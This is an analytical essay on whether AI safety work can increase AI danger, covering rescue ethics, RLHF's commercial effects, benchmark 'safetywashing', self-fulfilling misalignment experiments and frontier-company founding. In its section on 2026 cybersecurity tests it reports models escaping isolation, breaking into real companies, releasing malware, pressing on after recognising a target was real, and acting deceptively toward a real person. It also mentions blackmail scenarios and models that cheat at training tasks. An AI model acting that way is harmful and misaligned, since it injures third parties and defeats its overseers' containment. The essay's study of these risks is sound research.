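# The duty to reduce AI danger when the attempt may increase it

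## Beneficence, rescue and the helper who may make things worse

AI safety work covers research, testing, policy work and campaigning meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Most people who take it up do so because they think others are in danger and that they can help. They are acting on what philosophers call the duty of beneficence, which is the duty to benefit others, including by preventing harm to them. Some safety work, though, may raise the danger. A technique that makes an AI system easier to steer also makes it easier to sell, and may bring more powerful systems sooner. A well-funded safety institute may make a race between companies that ought to slow down look respectable. People in the field disagree about how often such things happen, and someone deciding whether to join or fund an effort often cannot tell whether it will raise or lower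 the danger. Moral philosophers have written much less about helpers who may make things worse than about how much a helper must give up.

The worst outcome that safety workers fear is the death of most or all people, and they describe two main ways it could happen. A person or a government could use an AI system to design a pathogen, or to attack the computers that run power, water and hospitals. Or a system could itself act against human wishes. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well on its training tasks, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet tell from those numbers what aims, if any, the training has produced. A system with the wrong aims and enough skill might deceive its supervisors, copy itself out of their reach and resist attempts to switch it off. Nothing like this has happened on a catastrophic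 scale, so past cases cannot supply a probability, and experts' estimates range from near zero to near certainty.

Some of the people who try to reduce AI danger work inside frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, study models' internals to try to work out what they are computing, and test models before release. Others test from outside, at non-profits such as METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, or in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Academics work on many of the same technical problems. Officials draft rules, campaigners press for a slower pace or a halt, and charitable foundations fund much of this work. Company engineers are the most likely to be suspected of making things worse, since they work for firms building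 the technology they fear, but campaigners and donors can also do damage.

### The duty to help and the duty not to harm

The best-known argument for a demanding duty to help dates from November 1971, when people in East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care after a cyclone and a civil war. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In his illustration, now the standard one, a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He must wade in, because muddying his clothes is insignificant next to the child's death. Singer added that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help but don't makes a moral difference. On his view, people in rich countries therefore have a duty to give to famine relief, which they mistake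 for charity.

Few philosophers accept a duty this demanding. Tom Beauchamp, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, describes a continuum that runs from weak obligations, such as holding a heavy door, through strict ones, such as aiding an injured person in the next seat after a car crash, to ideals that go beyond duty. The duty of rescue is a strict obligation to save someone from grave harm when one can do so with modest sacrifice. The chapter *Distributive Justice and Beneficence* distinguishes it from a looser duty to contribute substantially, over a lifetime, to people in need. The looser duty lets each person choose how and when to contribute, a choice that a passer-by at the pond does not have.

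T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle of 1998 is a much-cited statement of the strict duty. In the wording that *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* reproduces, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when one could do so "by making only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". Scanlon also lets past rescues count, so that the demand does not grow without limit. Beauchamp, who wrote a widely used textbook of medical ethics with James Childress, gives a fuller list of conditions. A person has an obligation to help another when:

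- the other person risks a significant loss of, or damage to, some basic interest;
- the helper's action, alone or together with other people's, is necessary to prevent the loss;
- the action is likely to prevent it;
- the action brings no significant risk, cost or burden to the helper;
- the benefit that the other person can expect outweighs any burden the helper is likely to bear.

Bioethicists dispute the limit on the helper's burden most. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, object that it demands too little. Many would say that a man who could stop a train by pushing his expensive sports car onto the track must do so if a child is caught there. Rulli and Millum also point out that members of some professions have heavier duties than bystanders because of the profession's history, an implicit contract with society and each member's free choice to join. A firefighter,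 for example, must take risks that a passer-by need not. A safety researcher chooses her role as freely as a firefighter does, but her occupation is young and has no settled understanding with the public, so it is unclear how far the comparison holds.

*The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) gives the classic account of beneficence, the duty to help others, and non-maleficence, the duty not to harm them, as separate duties. Ross held that we have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, and that each one settles what we ought to do unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose has a prima facie duty to turn up, but should break the promise if he can prevent a serious accident on the way. Ross's list includes both beneficence and not injuring others, and he thought the second duty "of a more stringent character". He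 wrote that we do not in general think it right to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one to give alms to another.

Bernard Gert went further and denied that there is any general obligation to help. On his theory, as Beauchamp reports it, the moral rules forbid causing harm, and helping is an ideal that binds only people whose role requires it. Someone with no such role who ignored AI risk all her life would break none of Gert's rules, while a well-meaning campaigner who made the danger worse might. Most moral philosophers side with Ross in recognising both a duty to help and a duty not to harm. Philosophers dispute how much stricter the duty not to harm is, and whether it stays stricter when harm is only possible. In both of Ross's examples the agent harms one person to benefit another, whereas a safety effort that goes wrong endangers the same people it was supposed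 to protect.

### Rescues that injure the person rescued

Beauchamp's conditions hardly address the helper who may make things worse, because the burden they limit is the helper's own. A clumsy swimmer who breaks a child's arm while dragging her ashore meets all of them, which seems right, since a broken arm is better than drowning. It is harder to say whether they cover a swimmer who has a fair chance of saving a child clinging to a rock and some chance of knocking her off it. He may still be "likely" to prevent the loss. If the expected benefit to the child is read as a net figure, with the chance of drowning her already subtracted, the conditions cover the case to some extent. But they compare the child's benefit with the helper's burden, and they don't limit how much danger a rescuer may add. Scanlon's principle has the same gap. So does the definition in *Quarantine, isolation and the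 duty of easy rescue in public health*, which includes a foreseeable risk of disability or death among the burdens of rescue, but only for the person who acts.

Singer's principle that we should prevent bad things from happening makes an exception for help that causes comparable harm. Readers tend to overlook this because in his example of saving a child from a pond, the rescuer only gets muddy. Singer explained that "without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance" means, among other things, "without causing anything else comparably bad to happen". The principle therefore does not support a rescuer who drowns one child in saving another. This condition is easiest to apply when the rescuer knows what he will cause. Singer gave little attention to rescuers who do not know, partly because he thought relief in Bengal involved little of this uncertainty. He argued that expert observers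 and supervisors could direct aid to a refugee there almost as effectively as a neighbour could deliver it down the street.

*When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* starts from a toddler who is rescued from a pond but suffers a concussion. On this account, harm to the person rescued counts in deciding whether a rescue is too costly to be a duty. The toddler's interest in survival is the reason for the rescue, but the toddler has other interests, such as avoiding a head injury, that a rescuer can damage while serving the first. Counting that damage is therefore not double counting. Since nobody knows beforehand how a rescue will go, the test uses expected value, the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. There is a duty to assist only if the total for rescuer and rescued together is not below zero.

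The same account holds that the more important the interest, the smaller the chance of success that can still ground a duty. If an asteroid will kill everyone this weekend, a person with a rocket may have a duty to fire it even though it will probably miss. The example is persuasive, but it bears less on AI than it seems to, because a rocket that misses does no harm. It does not show that we would still have a duty to fire at long odds if the shot might bring the asteroid down sooner.

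Medical research offers a real case in which trying to help can cause harm. About 3% of brain scans of apparently healthy volunteers show something unexpected, and some bioethicists, including Koplin and colleagues, argue that the duty of easy rescue obliges researchers to look for serious lesions and tell the volunteers about them. Nix (2026), in *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, disagrees for three reasons: screening accurate enough to avoid most false alarms would cost researchers too much, false alarms burden volunteers, and even a volunteer with a real lesion may not benefit. Nix cites a study of 1,000 scans, 21 of which showed a potentially serious lesion. Specially trained radiographers flagged 66 scans and were right about 5. Radiologists, who are doctors trained for years to read images, caught all 21 but also raised 158 false alarms, which bring anxiety,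 further tests and sometimes financial or insurance problems. Even a correct finding does not always lead to treatment. In one group of 98 patients with a certain kind of symptomless cyst, 93 still needed no surgery after ten years.

Nix concludes that the duty of easy rescue applies only where it is virtually certain that the burden on the rescuer will be slight, that the burden on the endangered person will be slight, and that the endangered person will benefit. He takes these conditions from the stock examples, Singer's pond and Jeremy Bentham's case of a man with water at hand who stands and laughs when a woman's head-dress catches fire. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* uses a much looser definition, on which a rescue is easy when the expected burden on the rescuer is small and the expected benefit to the other person is large, so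 a large benefit need only be sufficiently likely.

Nix is right that the stock examples of rescue involve certainty, but this does not prove that the duty requires it, because such examples are simplified to make one point at a time. His argument also covers only the duty of easy rescue. He allows that researchers may have other good reasons to look for lesions. The wider duty of beneficence, or a professional role, could still require an uncertain effort that fails his test.

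### Success, failure, waste and backfire

Arguments about whether safety work "does harm" often group together results that differ morally. Each result is a comparison with what would have happened without the effort. *Distributive Justice and Beneficence* defines benefit in a similar way: a person benefits when she ends up better off than she would have been otherwise, and harm is the converse. An effort succeeds if the danger ends up lower than it would have been, backfires if it ends up higher, and fails if it ends up the same, as when the man wades in but cannot reach the child, who drowns as she would have anyway. Waste is measured against the best other use of the same resources. A lifeboat crew that saves one swimmer when it could have saved ten others just as easily has succeeded but wasted resources.

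Nobody in the lifeboat case is worse off than if the crew had stayed ashore. The ten can still complain about how the crew chose to help, and the strength of their complaint depends on how far beneficence obliges people to help where they can do the most good. Singer's view leaves little room for choosing to save the one, while the looser, lifelong duty to contribute leaves a good deal. On either view, the remedy for wasted effort is to help differently.

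An attempt to help that backfires leaves people worse off than if the helper had done nothing. The duty not to harm then applies, and doing nothing becomes a serious option, as it never does when the only risk is wasted effort. Someone whose effort backfired must answer for adding to the danger, a charge that someone who held back can deny. This defence relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Philosophers who accept the distinction hold that causing a harm is harder to justify than letting it happen.

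Whether a failed effort counts as waste or backfire can depend on whom one is judging. Suppose a foundation gives a million dollars to a safety group that achieves nothing, and would otherwise have given it to a better group that would have lowered the risk. The foundation has wasted its money, since keeping it in the bank would have protected nobody either. The group's case is worse. If it had never asked for the grant, the better group would have had the money and everyone would face a lower risk, so by the comparison that defines backfire, its fund-raising backfired. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* describes a similar case, in which a rescuer who will concuss a toddler goes in ahead of someone who would have brought the child out unhurt. In that case, getting in the way of a better rescuer weakens the duty to help without cancelling it.

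### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, everyone faces a 10% risk of death from AI. Someone can launch an effort, perhaps a research programme, that has a 60% chance of cutting the risk to 8% and a 40% chance of raising it to 12%. No further study can show beforehand which will happen. The money has no better use, and the effort is certain to either lower or raise the risk, so waste and lack of effect are not at issue.

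If the effort goes ahead, each person's average risk is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 12% = 9.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points below the risk of doing nothing. In a world of eight billion people, that means 32 million fewer expected deaths. If the effort backfires, expected deaths are 160 million higher than if nobody had tried. Success lowers the risk by two points and backfire raises it by two, so the effort reduces the average risk only because success is more likely than backfire.

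The tests give different results in this case. The effort passes the expected-value test in *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* if it requires little sacrifice from the helper. It fails Nix's test, because neither the benefit nor the absence of harm is close to certain. It is doubtful whether the effort meets Beauchamp's "likely" condition, since it will probably lower the danger but would still leave four-fifths of it. Singer's clause about causing something comparably bad clearly applies if the effort backfires, but he did not say what to do when there is a 40% chance that it will. Ross would weigh two duties, and the stricter one favors holding back.

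Must someone who could launch the effort do so, may she, or is it wrong for her to try?

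## Safety research that makes AI more capable or causes harm directly

Nobody can guess a real effort's chance of backfiring, like the 40% in that example, without first working out how the effort might raise the danger. People who work on AI safety have thought about this a good deal. A list posted online in June 2026 includes badly designed regulation, activism that turns people against the cause, and attempts to control AI systems that make the systems hostile. Other entries concern technical safety research, which may make AI systems more capable as a side effect (a "capability externality") or produce misleading results that make systems look safer than they are. One reader of the list added that safety tools can introduce weaknesses of their own, as security software often does. The compiler left out one other worry as implausible, that AI models learn to behave like the dangerous AI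 in stories included in their training text.

### Training on human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as safety research. Nobody knows how to write a rule that picks out good behaviour in every situation, but people can often tell which of two attempts is better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, turned such judgments into a training method. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and chose the better clip. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The program then adjusted its behaviour through practice to earn higher scores from the reward model, so a modest number of human judgments could guide a great deal of practice.

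In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he never expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be enough for very capable systems, because people are bad at judging the consequences of complicated actions, and a system that deceives its supervisors may behave well until it is too late to stop it. But he thought that the simplest plausible ways of making AI safe would rely on human judgment, perhaps with help from AI systems. He also thought researchers would struggle to work on the harder versions until somebody had made the basic one work.

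OpenAI applied the method to language models, most visibly in InstructGPT (2022). A model that has learned only to continue text is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI first paid people to write good answers and trained the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model was trained on the rankings. Finally, the language model was trained to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and knew more, because the smaller model was better at doing what they asked.

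At the end of November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest growth they could recall for a consumer internet product. Some people working on AI safety concluded that their field had supplied the last part needed for a product that set Google and Microsoft racing each other.

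Christiano disagreed. He thought imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other crude fixes could make up much of the difference. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody with no interest in safety would develop it. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress. He made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

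Christiano also doubted that keeping models hard to use would produce a useful delay. He thought people would underestimate what the models could do, and progress would then be faster and more abrupt once they found out. He compared the idea to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against taxation. He expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, which makes an early delay less useful. One reader replied that a late discovery would do no harm if people then agreed not to rush. Christiano assumed they would rush, which seems the safer assumption given what Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

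In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano called the $10 billion unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting all spending on AI in 2023, by large companies as well as start-ups, which the critic put at $200–500 billion. Christiano accepted the resulting increase of 2–5% and guessed that it would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He estimated the overall effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, because he thought the money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up dangerous work three to five times as much as an average dollar spent on AI, and because he allowed for a small chance that the release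 had transformed the AI race.

The critic attributed half of his estimated speedup to RLHF, which would be four to eight weeks. All these figures are guesses by people with a stake in the argument. Both men thought the release had sped things up, but their estimates differed by a factor of about four to eight. Neither quantified the benefits of RLHF, so their figures cannot show whether the work did more harm than good. The critic worried less about the weeks themselves than about new competitors, since he expected regulation to be harder with both Google and Microsoft in the race.

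There is some evidence on whether imitation would have worked as well as RLHF. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had offered customers two related models, one tuned on highly rated answers without a reward model and a later one tuned with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, and thought that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. A reader who had run small dialogue tests found the earlier model unimpressive and ChatGPT much better. The two models may also have differed in other ways, such as their original training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which behaved so aggressively towards users that he called it economically unviable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, Sydney supports the critic's case,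 but it shows only that Microsoft's substitute was worse, not how soon another company would have developed RLHF.

A further objection, raised in replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, is that the safety researchers' work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding AI up if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most scientific work mainly makes things happen sooner or in a different way, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. Both points are right, but the first weakens his defence. If RLHF was going to arrive soon anyway, the harm of developing it early was small, and so was much of the benefit. The safety researchers can claim a larger benefit only if they used the extra time well or developed the method more safely than others would have.

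People now raise the same worry about interpretability, the study of what models compute internally. Someone who understands how a model produces a skill may be able to build a model that has more of it. One traceable case involves an alternative to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described small circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In 2022 a group working on the alternative tested its designs on a task related to this finding. The finding helped the group see what older designs lacked. It is hard to say how much time it saved them, and nothing suggests an effect as large as the one people attribute to RLHF.

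Christiano also favours building small, harmless examples of dangerous behaviour to study. A commenter objected that the best examples would advance capabilities, because a present-day system most closely resembles a future lethal one when both get their abilities in the same way. This is a problem for any safety research that aims to be realistic, even if it has no commercial application. It gives researchers a reason to prefer examples in which the bad behaviour is realistic but the system's abilities are ordinary.

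### Safety scores that rise with capability

A researcher who wants to avoid capability externalities has to distinguish progress in safety from progress in general capabilities. Most of the field measures both with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far safety benchmarks measure something separate from general capabilities.

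They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics problems and common-sense reasoning. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 70% of the variation, and they treated it as each model's capability score. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% when two rankings are identical, zero when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, they noted that students' scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. They counted correlations below 40% as low.

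| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −42.8% |
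| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −86.0% |

Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark they examined so that a higher number meant a safer model. Scores on around half of them tracked capability closely. A company can improve its results on those benchmarks by building a larger model and then present that model as safer, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". On some other benchmarks, more capable models did worse because they flattered users more and had more knowledge that an attacker could use.

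Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the formula used to measure it can decide whether it appears to track accuracy. The Brier score, a common formula that also rewards accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, compared with only 20.1% for a formula that leaves accuracy out.

These correlations are weaker evidence of backfire than the paper's title suggests. They come from comparing models of different sizes, so they predict how a score changes when a company scales up. They do not show that any safety technique works by making a model more capable. To find that out, a researcher can apply the technique to a single model and test its general ability before and after. Ren and colleagues know this, but they think that good practice in using benchmarks tends to erode. Their example is a bias test called BBQ. Half of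 its questions can be answered from the text provided, and its designers included that half only for comparison. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on that half as a measure of safety. The most likely result is that researchers waste years on problems that larger models would have solved without them. The research backfires when a team raises its safety score by making a model more capable, or when somebody releases a dangerous model because it scored well.

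Two studies from 2026 used newer models and found less clear-cut results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently, so a model's score on one test of a safety property may be a poor guide to its score on another. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

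*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and tested up to 22 models. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results. Models' main R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a standard test of general knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for a different score calculated from the same answers, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled safe.

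That last figure was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, and it fell to 0.16 once they had tested twenty. *Safetywashing* covers twenty-six models, which is not many more, so its individual percentages are somewhat uncertain even if the broad pattern holds. Wang and colleagues also compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour, which fits the lower half of the table above.

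### Tests that reached real systems

To measure how well a model can attack computers, testers have to let it try. They often switch off the public version's safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or companies.

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Isolation is the main protection in such tests, and it failed against the skill OpenAI was measuring. Testers therefore need the strongest containment for the models whose abilities they know least about.

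The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm running the test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model released harmful software that ran on 15 real machines.

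Anthropic reported that the three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, concluded in its written reasoning that it was dealing with a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic described the episode as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims, and warned against reading much into a comparison of three incidents. This account comes from an interested party, though Anthropic was also discussing an outside review with METR.

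On 28 July, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. They had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. The institute's report nevertheless called one sequence of actions by Mythos its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper as stating that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of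 no real-world harm.

The rate was about one in 23,500 for Anthropic (six runs in 141,006) and about one in twelve for AISI (ten in 122). These rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the models are, because Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test and AISI's covers one exercise with the internet switched on. They do suggest that much depends on the design of the test. AISI accepted more risk to get realistic conditions. Anthropic had not meant to accept any risk, and its error went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either.

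Unlike in the RLHF case, nobody needs to estimate what would have happened without these tests, because those models would not have attacked those companies on those days. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, so for this kind of harm the safety test was more dangerous than ordinary use. The known damage was small, however, and if nobody had measured these abilities, developers would have had to choose safeguards without knowing what the models could do. The tests therefore probably did not raise the overall danger from AI, even though they did harm. But a model capable of causing a catastrophe could do so during a test, and the incidents of 2026 show that three well-resourced organisations did not reliably keep their tests apart from the real world.

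### Writing about dangerous AI

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and safety researchers' descriptions of how an AI system might deceive its makers. Some researchers fear that a model asked to act as an AI assistant may behave like the AI systems described in that text. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A system is misaligned when its aims differ from those its makers intended. If these researchers are right, a safety researcher could add to the danger by publishing even a careful warning.

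In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model received ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and hostile fictional machines. For a third, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly. For a fourth, they added a similar quantity in which AI systems faced the same temptations and behaved well. The invented documents imitated research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

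They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, which a language model had written from AI safety texts. Each scenario offered two actions, one of which served the AI system's own power or survival at the expense of its instructions. The invented documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
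|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The compiler of the June list gave two reasons for discounting this worry. Training data contains much besides stories of AI doom, and companies do a lot of further training to move models away from simply imitating that data. On the first point, the extra text on badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points, and not at all on the textbook scenarios. Even that rise took far more text than any researcher will ever publish. A model that chose at random would make the bad choice half the time, so a rate of 51% is hard to distinguish from random choice.

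The filtered model is stronger evidence that text already on the internet has some effect. Removing existing discussion of AI from its training data reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% on the textbook scenarios. But the filter removed roughly 9% of the documents in the main training set, including ordinary news about AI and science fiction as well as safety research, so the experiment cannot show what share of the difference, if any, comes from people who write about AI safety.

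Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what the worry predicts. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model whose training data included examples of it. The benefit of good examples lasted better. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Some of their other models, which were given the text about badly behaved AI only late in training, did stay worse after the further training.

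There is also reason not to rely too heavily on further training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Standard safety training made these models behave well in ordinary conversation, but they still misbehaved when acting as agents. The misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating on a task and being bad in general. This supports the idea that what a model has read about a behaviour affects what it does later.

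Tice and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. Their models are far less capable than the best current ones, choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and they could not afford to repeat the training to measure how much the results vary by chance. Their further training was also simpler than what frontier companies use. As it stands, the evidence gives the list's compiler good grounds for thinking that one more paper on deceptive AI does very little harm. It gives less support to the view that training data hardly matters, since good examples cut bad choices by 36 points and the filter cut them by 14. A company worried about what its models have read would gain more by adding several million documents about well-behaved AI than by asking safety researchers to stop writing, though the added documents lower scores on tests of general ability by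 two to four points.

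## Safety efforts that feed a race, reassure falsely or draw resources away

Safety work can also raise the danger by changing how companies, governments and the public behave. A careful new company may push its rivals to hurry. A promise to be careful may persuade legislators that they can wait. Because this harm depends on other people's decisions, it is harder to trace than the harm from a test that breaks into a stranger's database. Much of the evidence is historical or comes from people with a stake in the answer.

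### Companies founded out of worry about AI

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email later released in a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that nobody could stop AI's development and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI with several others that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, intending to put more weight on safety.

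The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore reacting in part to a company they did not trust to lead. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took it seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and all these founders had other motives too, including scientific ambition and the hope of curing diseases, but the people who warned loudest about AI did help recruit some of the people who built it.

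Some donors who worried about AI danger also helped pay for AI development. Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation that funded work on global catastrophic risks, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, far more than it had given to any other group working on AI danger. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance there with one other member. The foundation expected a few leading companies to determine how AI turned out, and thought that working closely with one of them would help it encourage safety research and make concern about AI risk respectable. It thought that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. The foundation said it was willing to invest a lot in this field for a small chance of a very large effect.

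The foundation knew that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art. It did not discuss in its published reasoning whether $10 million a year might bring dangerous systems sooner. It planned to ask, when the three years ended, whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for good or was becoming one with the foundation's help. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, were advising it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

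The effect of the grant depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Someone who later reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have got going at effectively zero. They thought it had other backers and would probably have raised its next round sooner than 2019. A critic replied that leading-edge research is a gamble and more money buys more attempts, so the grant must have raised the odds of a breakthrough at least slightly. That is true, but the increase is small if other money was available. The grant's benefit is just as hard to establish, because nobody can say what OpenAI's board would have decided with someone else in Karnofsky's seat.

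### Careful companies at the front

The usual defence of a safety-minded frontier company is that its rivals copy its good habits. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, that competitors must match responsible practices or lose talented recruits, and that detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight. Amodei says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

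That is one chief executive's account of his own recruiting, but there is independent evidence that practices spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

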